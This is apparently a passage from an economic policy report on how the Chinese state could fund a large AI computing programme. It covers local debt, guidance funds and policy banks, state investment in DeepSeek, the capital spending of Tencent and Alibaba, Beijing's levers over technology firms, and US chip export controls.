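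Beijing wants fewer local subsidies in general. BOFIT reports that some regions still grant unauthorised tax exemptions and subsidies, which the finance ministry plans to tackle this year. Officials told the IMF that they would restrain local support that conflicts with national priorities and keep supporting favoured new industries. Computing is a national priority, so local support for it will probably continue. However, localities have less to give. The IMF finds that cash and land subsidies to industry have declined, while tax benefits have grown.

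### Which provinces can still pay

In 2023 the State Council restricted borrowing by financing vehicles in 12 heavily indebted regions and told those regions to halt or delay many publicly funded projects. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were on the list, although Inner Mongolia announced in 2025 that it had come off. Some of the regions that have offered data centres the cheapest power have therefore been among the least able to build them with their own money. The order exempted projects that the central government approved, so Beijing can still build there.

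The finance ministry lets some financially stronger local governments approve and issue special-purpose bonds without its project-by-project review. This pilot began in late 2024 in places such as Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, and the ministry plans to extend it, according to Caixin Global's *China Maps 2026 Fiscal Push to Boost Demand, Curb Local Debt* (2026). These places include the home cities of many leading AI companies. Shenzhen, which is in Guangdong, can afford its voucher scheme many times over.

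Local banks widen the difference between provinces. In the IMF's sample of regional banks, problem loans in 2024 were heaviest in the north-eastern provinces of Liaoning, Heilongjiang and Jilin, and lightest in Jiangsu and Anhui. Revenue growth, however, was fastest in the west in the first ten months of 2026, at 4.3 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the east and 1 per cent in the centre. One good year does little to help a province with large old debts, but it means that not all weak provinces are getting weaker.

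In October 2026 Beijing let localities borrow 550 billion yuan under unused debt quotas, with 300 billion for county and district budgets and 250 billion for infrastructure (Cheng (2026), in *Beijing Lets Local Governments Tap 550 Billion Yuan in Unused Debt Quotas*). The infrastructure money for the whole country was less than the cost of one of Huang's data centres.

### Does local debt rule out a large programme?

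Local government debt rules out a state-directed AGI effort in which Beijing tells every province to build a large AI cluster from its own resources, as provinces once built roads and industrial parks. Many provinces would have to borrow through financing vehicles that Beijing is shutting down, and the result would probably be scattered data centres of uneven quality.

If the central government paid for a 400 billion yuan programme instead, the bond market could absorb the borrowing. The debt swap alone uses 2.8 trillion yuan of bonds a year, seven times that amount, although most of this borrowing is refinancing rather than new spending. The IMF rates the overall risk to China's public finances as moderate, despite its high estimate of total debt.

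Beijing could take over the cost by buying the chips and buildings itself, giving localities grants, or relieving them of old debts so that they can borrow more. The broker's note that CFi.CN summarises mentions proposals to replace local financing vehicles' bonds with treasury bonds and to create a central body to consolidate their debts. The shift to central borrowing has already begun on a smaller scale. Caixin calculates that the central government is taking on more than 56 per cent of new government debt in 2026.

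If Beijing took over everything the IMF counts as LGFV debt, central government debt would rise from 29 to about 80 per cent of GDP. At an assumed rate of 2.5 per cent, interest on the added debt would be nearly 1.8 trillion yuan a year, twice the central government's present interest bill. LGFVs already pay interest on this debt, mostly at higher rates, so total interest payments would fall. But Beijing would lose much of the borrowing room that makes an AI programme look affordable. It is unlikely to take over that much, since some LGFVs can service their own debt and creditors could bear part of the losses.

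A rescue would also weaken financial discipline. The finance ministry has promised to end the expectation of bailouts, and the IMF warns that repeated rescues encourage localities and their lenders to take the same risks again. The central government could avoid this problem by paying for new data centres directly, but cities with none of their own money in a project would have less reason to find tenants or keep costs down, and more reason to ask for a larger data centre.

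## State investment funds and policy banks

The Chinese state also pays for technology by buying shares in companies through investment funds and by lending through state banks. Much of this money is not counted in the official deficit. It differs from a grant because the state expects to sell the shares or collect the debt.

### How a guidance fund works

A ministry, province or city starts a government guidance fund with state money to draw other capital into chosen industries. The investors who supply the money, known as limited partners, usually let a fund manager choose the companies. In June 2026, nine companies owned by the Beijing city government and the district of Daxing set up a typical guidance fund worth 22 billion yuan. According to *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金* (姚, 2026), a subsidiary of one of the nine companies manages the fund, which will run for 15 years. It will buy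 shares in companies directly and seed a smaller technology fund.

National funds have more layers. Leia Wang describes them in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in August 2026 and based partly on interviews with Chinese investors. In the national venture capital guidance fund, a central company invests in regional funds, which invest in smaller funds that private firms usually run. The private firms contribute expertise and find other investors, but government investors often review or veto individual deals.

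Local officials and private fund managers each attach their own terms. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave, so they often require a company to bring some investment back to the locality. Private managers rely on redemption clauses, which require a company to buy back an investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as listing on a stock market by a set date. Wang reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain such a clause, and that the founder is personally liable in about two-thirds of cases. A start-up that took 50 million yuan at an assumed 8 per cent simple interest and failed to list within five years would owe 70 million yuan.

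These terms shorten the investment period. The funds nominally last 15 to 20 years, but Wang finds that companies often face demands for returns within three to five. A robot maker with orders can meet such demands, but a laboratory that spends heavily on research and has little to sell would find it much harder.

### Announced size and money paid

By the end of 2024, 2,178 guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan in committed capital, according to figures Wang takes from the research firm Zero2IPO. Some of these funds finance ordinary infrastructure. The rest had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62 per cent of their combined target of 10.39 trillion. Commitments are promises of capital, which investors generally pay in stages as the manager finds companies to back.

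Adding up fund sizes can also count the same money twice. 姚 lists a Hubei provincial fund for humanoid robots among the investors in a new 1 billion yuan AI fund in Wuhan. If the provincial fund supplied 200 million yuan, the sizes of both funds would include that money, although companies could receive it only once.

### The three national funds

| Fund | Set up | Size (billion yuan) | Main backers | Purpose |
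|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase III | 2024 | 344 | Finance ministry, China Development Bank, state commercial banks | Chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI industry fund | January 2025 | 60 | Industry and finance ministries, with money from Big Fund III | Young companies across the AI supply chain |
| National venture capital guidance fund | Late 2025 | 100 | NDRC and finance ministry | Young companies in AI, quantum technology, drugs and other fields |

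The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, began in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan. Beijing added 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. According to Wang, the early money went to companies along the whole supply chain, including the chip manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, and the equipment makers NAURA and Piotech.

Phase III's 344 billion yuan comes from 19 investors. Company filings from May 2024 show 60 billion yuan from the finance ministry, 36 billion from the investment arm of the China Development Bank and 114 billion from six state commercial banks. The banks told their own shareholders that they expected to pay over ten years. If all 19 investors paid in equal instalments over ten years, phase III would receive about 34 billion yuan a year, less than a tenth of the cost of the one-gigawatt data centre that Jensen Huang described. At the end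 of 2024, phase III committed 93 billion and 71 billion of its 344 billion yuan to two funds under separate managers.

The national AI fund followed in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip export controls. In October 2026 an industry ministry official said the fund had backed a batch of projects, as 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reported. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a commentary on state funds, complained that the official had not named the companies or disclosed the amounts. The best-documented investment is in DeepSeek, which reportedly received about 2 billion yuan in 2026, or 3 per cent of the fund's capital.

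The NDRC announced the venture capital guidance fund in March 2025. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* gave its size as $138 billion, or about 1 trillion yuan, which is the amount the government hopes to raise from all sources over the fund's life. The national fund itself has 100 billion yuan. It puts money into three regional funds, for the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta and the area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou, each with registered capital of roughly 30 billion to 47 billion yuan. Wang counts more than 25 deals since their launch, in chips, quantum technology, medicine, AI and other fields.

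The three national funds add up to 504 billion yuan, but Wang describes the AI fund as partly drawn from Big Fund III, so the total without double counting is between 444 billion and 504 billion. Either amount would pay for one of Huang's data centres and part of another, but only if the funds could spend all their money at once and supported nothing else.

### Policy banks and project equity

China has three policy banks: the China Development Bank, the Export-Import Bank of China and the Agricultural Development Bank of China. They raise most of their money by selling bonds, which investors consider almost as safe as treasury bonds, and make long-term loans to projects the government favours. Their borrowing does not appear in any of the four official budgets.

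Chinese rules require the owners of a construction project to supply a minimum share of its cost as equity, often 20 per cent, and localities with falling land revenue struggle to find the money. The government therefore created "new policy-based financial instruments". The policy banks use these to raise money and invest it as equity in a project, which can then borrow the rest. The NDRC describes the instruments' purpose in 2025 as replenishing "capital for major projects".

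The policy banks' financial instruments came to 500 billion yuan in 2025 and 800 billion in 2026. If a one-gigawatt data centre costs 400 billion yuan and needs 20 per cent equity, the policy banks could put in 80 billion and other banks could lend the remaining 320 billion. The whole 2026 quota could then support ten such data centres.

In practice, the government has spread the money thinly. The NDRC said in late 2025 that the first 500 billion yuan had gone to more than 2,300 projects, an average of about 220 million yuan each. The 80 billion yuan in the example would be more than 350 times that average.

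Repayment is a harder problem because a frontier data centre needs new chips every few years, whereas a toll road can earn money for decades. If the banks wanted their 320 billion yuan back in five years at an assumed 3 per cent interest, the project would have to repay about 70 billion yuan a year, on top of its electricity and staff costs. A frontier laboratory might not earn enough to pay a rent that covered this. The state could allow slower repayment, but the project would then still be paying for the old chips when it needed new ones, and the policy banks or the treasury would eventually bear any loss.

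### The state's share of venture capital

In 2024, state-owned capital supplied 82 per cent of the new money that limited partners put into Chinese venture funds, according to Wang. The share was high partly because other investors had left, and total fundraising that year was close to its lowest in a decade. Foreign investors took part in 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 but about 20 per cent in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. Chinese rules on asset management cut off much of the domestic private money, and Beijing's 2021 campaign against large internet companies discouraged more.

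The Chinese state has become a more active investor in AI. Fortune (2026) cites estimates by the data firm PitchBook that government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Chinese AI companies still raise less than they did in 2021, with totals of $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, compared with $23.3 billion in 2021.

Beijing also has some control over the remaining foreign investment. Fortune reports that in April 2026 the NDRC told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without permission. The order makes Chinese investors, many of them state-backed, more important to these companies.

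The 82 per cent figure measures money going into venture funds. It leaves out technology companies that buy shares in start-ups directly, as Tencent did with DeepSeek.

### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company with hedge-fund profits until 2026. In May of that year, press reports named the Big Fund as the lead investor in its first outside funding round. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* noted that none of the companies had commented, but Fortune later reported as fact that the money had come from the Chinese government.

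DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in the round that closed in June, including a reported 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？* (叶, 2026) puts the national AI fund's investment at about 980 million yuan. Public records support that amount. The company register shows the fund with 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026), and an investor's filing valued the company at more than 350 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, a 0.28 per cent stake is worth 980 million. The Big Fund is not on the reported list of investors, though some of its money may have arrived through the AI fund.

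The state put in much more in the autumn. DeepSeek raised a reported 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. 智东西 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet that summarised The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, puts state investors' share at 27 per cent, up from 2 per cent in June. The company register allows a rough check. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists each investor's share of the partnership that holds the new stake. Since Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653 per cent, each percentage point is worth about 1.05 billion:

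| State-linked investor | Share of partnership | Approximate amount (billion yuan) |
|---|---:|---:|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Two vehicles of the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| Fund linked to SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| National AI fund | Not listed | 1.0 (reported) |
| Total | | 28.7 |

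The total is 27 per cent of the money raised, so The Information's figure looks right. It could be too low, because other funds on the list may also have state investors. In the June round, for instance, 证券时报 found that several state banks held indirect stakes through the National Green Development Fund.

These stakes bring little control. Outside investors' money went into partnerships run by a company of which Liang owns 99 per cent (刘 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*), and the investors got no votes in either round (郑 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). The national AI fund was an exception in June, when it invested directly, kept its votes and avoided the five-year lock-up that bound the others, according to a report that Reuters relayed but could not verify. However, the fund's 0.28 per cent of the votes is too small a share to decide anything. Investors who asked for better terms were mostly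 told that there was no room to negotiate, according to 杨, and one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a partnership.

DeepSeek could set these terms because investors were competing for a stake. Most start-ups can't, and have to accept redemption clauses and local investment targets. The state could also influence DeepSeek by means other than shares, such as permits and access to computing power.

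The two rounds raised about 156.5 billion yuan, of which about 30 billion came from the state. The total is less than half the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, and would cover a little over two years of repayments on the loan in the earlier example. According to 智东西, DeepSeek doubled its target for the second round partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising.

### The record of state-funded technology

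Wang's main precedent for AI is China's electric-car industry. Between 2015 and 2019, about 500 Chinese electric-vehicle ventures started with the help of subsidies, tax breaks and easy production licences. Roughly 400 of them closed once subsidies shrank and competition grew. The survivors had learned to build cars cheaply, and China's industry now leads the world. In 2025, BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars, compared with Tesla's 1.64 million.

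The results in chips are good but harder to credit to the Big Fund alone, because the companies also benefited from cheap loans, tax breaks and American export controls that pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers. SMIC, YMTC and the equipment makers are now the core of a domestic supply chain. The NDRC reports that China's output of integrated circuits grew by 10.9 per cent in 2025 and the value of its chip exports by 27.4 per cent. Those totals include many simple chips, so they are a poor guide to China's progress in the advanced ones that AI needs.

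Corruption has added to the cost. In July 2022, China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, a former head of the firm that managed its investments. Investigators also detained Zhao Weiguo, who had led Tsinghua Unigroup, a heavily indebted chip group with close ties to the fund. Unigroup had defaulted on its bonds in 2020, and in May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes. YMTC, then a Unigroup subsidiary, survived its parent's collapse and kept making memory chips. Less than two years after the arrests, Beijing set up phase III of the fund, its largest so far. A few managers had great power over public money with too little supervision, but the scandal does not show that the money produced nothing.

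Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC) in Wuhan never made any chips for sale. Its founders, who had no record in the industry, promised in 2017 to make advanced chips in a project worth about 128 billion yuan. They hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and bought a lithography machine, which they later pledged to a bank for a loan. The local district provided land and money, but the private majority shareholder failed to pay in its promised capital. In 2020, after about 15 billion yuan had been invested, the district government warned that the project was short of funds. It then took over the company, which dismissed its staff in early 2021.

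HSMC was a local venture, not a Big Fund investment, and it failed because a district government could not judge what it was buying. That risk is smaller for a data centre, because officials can buy working chips from an established supplier and test them. It is just as large for a new AI laboratory, because officials would have to judge whether its researchers could build a frontier model, and a famous hire would be as weak a guide as it was in Wuhan.

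Backing many firms and letting them compete, as China did with electric cars, may also suit AGI badly. By mid-2023, China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. Competition among developers cut the price of using a model by more than 90 per cent, which helped AI spread. But Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the competition "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". If 130 developers shared the 145,000 H100s that Grok 4 needed, each would have about 1,100, a quarter of what Qwen3-Max used. A programme short of chips would have to choose a few laboratories before competition had shown which were best.

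## Technology companies' capital spending and the state's leverage over it

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, had capex of 166 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than DeepSeek raised in its two funding rounds. If the state could direct spending on this scale, it would need to borrow much less for an AGI programme.

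### Booked, paid and prepaid

Press reports often mix three measures of the same spending. Booked capex counts equipment when the company records the purchase, even if it has not yet paid. Capex payments count cash paid to suppliers. Prepayments are cash paid for computing that the company will receive later.

From July to September 2026, Tencent booked 81.4 billion yuan of capex and paid 65.1 billion, according to 郑 (2026), in *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*. Timing can explain such a gap, since Tencent typically has 60 days to pay its suppliers. In the same quarter of 2025, Tencent paid more than it booked, 20 billion yuan against 13 billion, as *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* explains. Booked capex rose by 527 per cent because the 2025 figure was low. Payments for operating capex, which make up nearly all of the cash total, rose by 257 per cent, according to CFi.CN's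 *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026).

Tencent's prepayments were larger than either figure. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex and a few other payments, was minus 69.1 billion yuan. Tencent told investors it would have been plus 16.9 billion without prepayments for computing, so the prepayments came to about 86 billion. Tencent deducts them from operating cash flow instead of counting them as capex, which suggests that much of the money is for rented computing. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) treats "cash capex" and "prepayments" as the same thing, but they were separate payments that totaled 151 billion yuan in three months.

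Alibaba's headline capex of 50.5 billion yuan for the September quarter is a cash measure. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) lists capex among the cash flows from investing, and the September figures are consistent with that method. Operating cash flow of 15.7 billion yuan minus capex of 50.5 billion gives minus 34.8 billion, very close to the reported free cash flow of minus 34.5 billion. The fair comparison is therefore with Tencent's 65.1 billion.

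| July to September 2026, billion yuan | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capex booked | – | 81.4 |
| Capex paid | 50.5 | 65.1 |
| Prepayments for computing | – | about 86 |
| Cash from operations | 15.7 | 2.6 |
| Free cash flow | −34.5 | −69.1 |

Prepayments also make it easy to count the same computing twice. Alibaba's customers pay in advance for cloud services, and 陈's *阿里最新财报* (2026) reports that a rise in these payments partly offset Alibaba's cash outflow. A national total that added these prepayments to Alibaba's capex would include both what customers pay to use the machines and what Alibaba pays to buy them.

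Higher spending does not always buy more computing. According to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), Alibaba attributed a 60 per cent year-on-year increase in capital spending to faster expansion, more expensive chip components, a larger number of ordinary processors for AI agents, and the timing of orders. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028. Tencent's capital spending also covers land, offices and intellectual property, though its *Results for the Three and Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) lists computer equipment and data centres first.

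### The annual total

Alibaba spent 118 billion yuan in the six months to September 2026, about as much as the 120 billion it put into AI and cloud computing in the year to September 2025 (Alibaba 2025). At that rate, it would spend 236 billion a year and use up its three-year budget of 380 billion in about 19 months.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is privately held and does not publish full accounts. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned 160 billion yuan of capex for 2026, including 85 billion for AI processors. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, is much smaller. Its cash flow figures for April to June 2025 imply capex of about 4 billion yuan, or roughly 15 billion a year at that rate.

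Tencent's capex for 2026 would reach about 231 billion yuan if it matched the third quarter's 65 billion in cash payments in the fourth. The four companies together would then spend roughly 640 billion yuan a year, or 0.44 per cent of GDP. That is 1.6 times the hypothetical state programme of 400 billion yuan, and would pay for one or two of the one-gigawatt data centres that Jensen Huang described. The total is only a guide to scale because it combines cash payments with booked spending, and planned spending with actual results, and includes some spending on data centres abroad.

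Of the three telecoms operators, China Mobile planned capital spending of 151 billion yuan for 2025, China Telecom 84 billion and China Unicom 55 billion. Most of this was for networks. China Mobile set aside 37 billion yuan, a quarter of its budget, for computing. If the other two had set aside the same share, the three would have spent about 72 billion yuan on computing, less than a third of Alibaba's recent annual rate.

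The state wholly owns the operators' parent groups, though the listed companies also have minority shareholders. The Party and the government choose the operators' leaders and can order the companies to give up income. In March 2018, Premier Li Keqiang used his work report to tell them to abolish domestic data-roaming charges and cut mobile data prices by at least 30 per cent that year. Beijing could redirect their computing budget with a similar order. As a base for an AGI programme, the operators are limited by their size and by not having the strongest models, which come from other companies.

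### How the companies pay

Alibaba used to generate more cash than it invested, with free cash flow of 73.9 billion yuan in the year to March 2025. The following year it reported an outflow of 46.6 billion yuan, which it attributed to spending on cloud infrastructure and on "quick commerce", in which companies compete to deliver meals and groceries within the hour (Alibaba 2026). Another 79 billion yuan flowed out over the next two quarters.

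Alibaba held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June 2026, down from 520.8 billion three months earlier. At the September quarter's rate of outflow, these reserves would last more than three years, although the total does not subtract Alibaba's debts. Alibaba also borrowed a net 11 billion yuan from banks between April and June. In August it sold HK$80 billion (about 69 billion yuan) of new shares and promised to spend all the proceeds on AI, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

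Another share sale would dilute Alibaba's existing shareholders more than it would have in December 2025. 凤凰网's *阿里三季度财报* (2026) reports that Alibaba's shares had fallen about 43 per cent since the start of the year when the company published its September results, and traded at HK$82.45 in Hong Kong the next morning. Raising HK$80 billion at that price would take 970 million new shares, compared with 564 million at the December price.

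Alibaba's reported profit overstates its financial health. Net profit for July to September was 64.4 billion yuan, but the company recorded 73.3 billion yuan in interest and investment income, much of it from revaluing shares it owns. Alibaba's adjusted profit, which excludes such items, was 19.9 billion yuan, well under half of its capital spending. Its online shops still earn most of its money, and their income from merchants' fees and advertising fell by 5 per cent.

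Tencent has a stronger business but has spent its reserves faster. At the end of March its cash exceeded its debts by 146.9 billion yuan. This had fallen to 58.2 billion by the end of June, and by the end of September Tencent had net debt of 13.7 billion. Its adjusted operating profit in the September quarter was 68.1 billion yuan, slightly more than it paid for capex. Tencent could keep investing at that rate without heavy borrowing, as long as the prepayments fall.

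Tencent's managers expect its prepayments to fall. CFi.CN reports that they called prepayments in the second and third quarters "abnormally high" and said that Tencent had now signed the long-term contracts it wanted. Tencent expects its capex payments, however, to stay near their current peak through 2027 and decline afterwards.

Alibaba expects to invest most heavily in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and to have positive free cash flow again in the second half of 2028. This forecast assumes suppliers deliver growing numbers of chips designed by T-Head, Alibaba's semiconductor unit. If they fall short, Alibaba may spend less, but it would also have less computing capacity to sell.

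On 19 November 2026, three days after Washington announced new restrictions on chip exports, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that the company might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that capital spending might also fall somewhat. At Huang's prices, 20 gigawatts would cost 6.8 trillion to 8.2 trillion yuan. Existing sites and cheaper equipment would reduce that cost, but Alibaba's recent spending of 236 billion yuan a year would have been far too little to meet the target even without the new restrictions. The plan depended on very fast growth in cloud revenue, which Alibaba now expects to be 30 to 45 per cent next year, below the 50 per cent or more that investors had hoped for.

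Wu also promised to invest more actively in domestic chips and their suppliers, so the likely cut to the global target does not imply lower spending in China. 财新网 reports that Alibaba expects T-Head to provide most of its new AI computing after 2027.

### The state's levers

**Approval of chip imports.** In December 2025, after President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, Chinese officials called in the largest technology companies to discuss whether to allow purchases, The Information reported. The first deliveries came in August 2026, under licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) names ByteDance and Tencent as the recipients. Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

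Import licences let Beijing decide how many scarce foreign chips enter the country and which companies get them. Beijing could require a company to work on a national programme in exchange for a licence. But it cannot approve more chips than Washington allows Nvidia to sell, and a company that does not need foreign chips has little reason to accept such a condition.

The Chinese state has pressed technology companies to buy domestic chips. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel tests and orders of the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

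This pressure can quickly cut off a foreign supplier, but companies don't necessarily spend the money on Chinese chips instead. Tencent's capital spending was only 13 billion yuan that quarter, and it told investors that its 2025 total would fall below its earlier guidance. American export controls also limited supply, so official pressure was at most part of the cause. A year later, the companies needed less pressure to use Chinese chips. Lau expects all Chinese developers to eventually rely on domestic chips, and Wu said domestic computing was "developing faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

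A golden share is a small stake that carries special rights. In April 2021, a company backed by the internet regulator's investment fund and other state bodies bought 1 per cent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries. The stake gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. State bodies have taken similar stakes in media subsidiaries of other internet companies.

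The state's golden share in a ByteDance subsidiary is better suited to supervising the company's content than to directing its investment. The director appointed through the share can object to content, see internal papers and warn officials early about plans they may dislike. But the director has only one of three board votes, so cannot pass a budget alone, and the parent group decides how much to invest in data centres.

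Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party members organise at work. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee usually has no formal power over investment, though senior managers may belong to it.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly in April 2018 after regulators closed the company's popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. He promised to strengthen Party work inside the company and said it would expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The company took on a large cost to satisfy the state, but the threat came from regulators with the power to close its products. ByteDance's internal Party committee gave officials a channel into the company, which would be useful for passing on priorities or identifying staff for a national project.

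The Chinese government can veto technology companies' foreign deals. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports. ByteDance then needed permission to sell the software that chooses users' videos, and no sale went through for more than five years. The NDRC's April 2026 order on American capital applies the same power to investment.

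Beijing can veto an investment to keep technology and ownership in China, but the veto doesn't replace the money the blocked investor would have brought.

Online games in China need a government licence before they can charge players. The regulator approved no new games from July 2021 to April 2022, and Tencent received no approval until September 2022. Tencent's revenue fell in spring 2022 for the first time since it listed, although a weak economy also contributed. Domestic games still brought in 47.3 billion yuan from April to June 2026, 23 per cent of Tencent's revenue, so another freeze would hurt the company.

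Since August 2023, companies have also had to pass a security assessment and register any public generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can keep a model off the market until its developer changes it, and they could offer faster approval to a company that cooperates on AGI. But withholding a games licence to force a company to invest in AI would reduce the income that pays for the investment.

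In November 2020, the Chinese authorities halted Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Ant, a payments company about one-third owned by Alibaba, had expected to raise about $34 billion. The decision showed that Beijing would stop even the largest listing, at great cost to investors, when it objected to a company's business.

State banks can influence companies by offering loans as well as by refusing them. Bank of China announced in January 2025 that it would provide 1 trillion yuan of financing to the AI industry over five years. A company with few assets might accept state priorities in exchange for a loan. Alibaba and Tencent have more choice because they earn large sums, can sell bonds abroad and have shares that trade outside the mainland. A bank that is willing to lend still can't make a company borrow for a project it expects to lose money on.

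### Are company budgets state resources?

The evidence that the state could direct technology companies' spending comes from 2021. During Beijing's campaign against large internet companies, Tencent set aside 50 billion yuan for social projects, then another 50 billion for "common prosperity", Xi Jinping's policy of reducing inequality. Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan to the same cause by 2025. No law required these commitments, but regulators could fine the companies, freeze their products and block their listings all at once, and the companies had little chance of stopping them in court. A request to support AGI would come with the same unspoken threats, and the work would be closer to what the companies already do than social projects were.

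Actual spending has lagged behind the pledges. Tencent reported 864 million yuan of costs for its social and common prosperity programmes and other donations in April to June 2026, about 1.5 per cent of its profit and 1.6 per cent of its capex for the quarter. It may have spent more in some earlier quarters, but a company can satisfy a political demand with a large promise and spread the payments over many years. That would be harder to do with an AGI programme that needed chips by a fixed date, and officials would have to monitor the programme closely.

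Alibaba's chief financial officer, Toby Xu, gives investors the opposite assurance. 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%* quotes him committing to invest prudently according to market conditions, raise the return on capital and restore positive free cash flow as soon as possible. Alibaba is incorporated in the Cayman Islands and its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Investors there can't overrule Beijing, but they can sell their shares, and Alibaba raised more money from share buyers in August than it had spent on capex in the whole previous quarter.

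Diverting computing capacity to a state project would affect customers sooner than shareholders. Alibaba's cloud and computing division had revenue of 61 billion yuan from July to September and an adjusted operating profit of 8.8 billion. If officials took a fifth of its capacity for a national laboratory without paying, and revenue fell in proportion while costs stayed the same, the division would lose 12.2 billion yuan of revenue a quarter and make a loss. Tencent would have a similar problem with WorkBuddy, its office AI agent, which has more than 10 million daily users and competes with Tencent's own researchers for computing.

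If the state paid the normal price instead, a fifth of Alibaba's capacity would cost about 49 billion yuan a year, an eighth of the 400 billion yuan programme. Alibaba would have good reason to agree, and the state would not have to wait for a new data centre. But this would be ordinary public spending, and Alibaba's capital spending would have saved the state little money.

Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian resources once it has declared a mobilisation, but it must pay compensation. Beijing could use the law to take existing machines, but requisition would be a poor way to finance new ones, because companies that expected to lose their data centres would build fewer and investors would be less willing to fund them.

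The second reading therefore fits the finances better, although the first is right about who would win an open conflict. Most of the state's levers block imports, sales, products or listings. They give Beijing great influence over which chips companies buy, where they install them and which customers they serve first, but are much less useful for making a company spend more than it can earn back.

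Companies would probably cooperate most readily where the national goal matched their own plans, as with domestic chips, larger clusters and better models. The state might be able to steer a fifth of the four companies' 640 billion yuan in annual spending, or about 130 billion, through licences, cheap loans and guaranteed purchases without driving away customers or investors. Directing most of the spending would require Beijing to cover the companies' lost income when Alibaba and Tencent are both spending more cash than they bring in.

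## Access to American chips under export controls

A Chinese company needs permission from both the American and Chinese governments to buy advanced American AI chips. The United States has restricted exports since October 2022, and China now restricts imports. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in data centres abroad, and smugglers have brought others into China.

### How the control works

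The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. At 8 bits it works about twice as fast, so its TPP is the same.

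BIS has rewritten the limits several times, and Nvidia has designed chips to fit under them. The October 2022 rule covered chips with both high arithmetic performance and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but almost the same arithmetic performance as the restricted chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* ended those sales in October 2023.

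Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic performance but very fast memory, so it was much better at running finished models than at training new ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, before Washington restricted sales in April 2025. Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, but Beijing then limited H20 imports itself.

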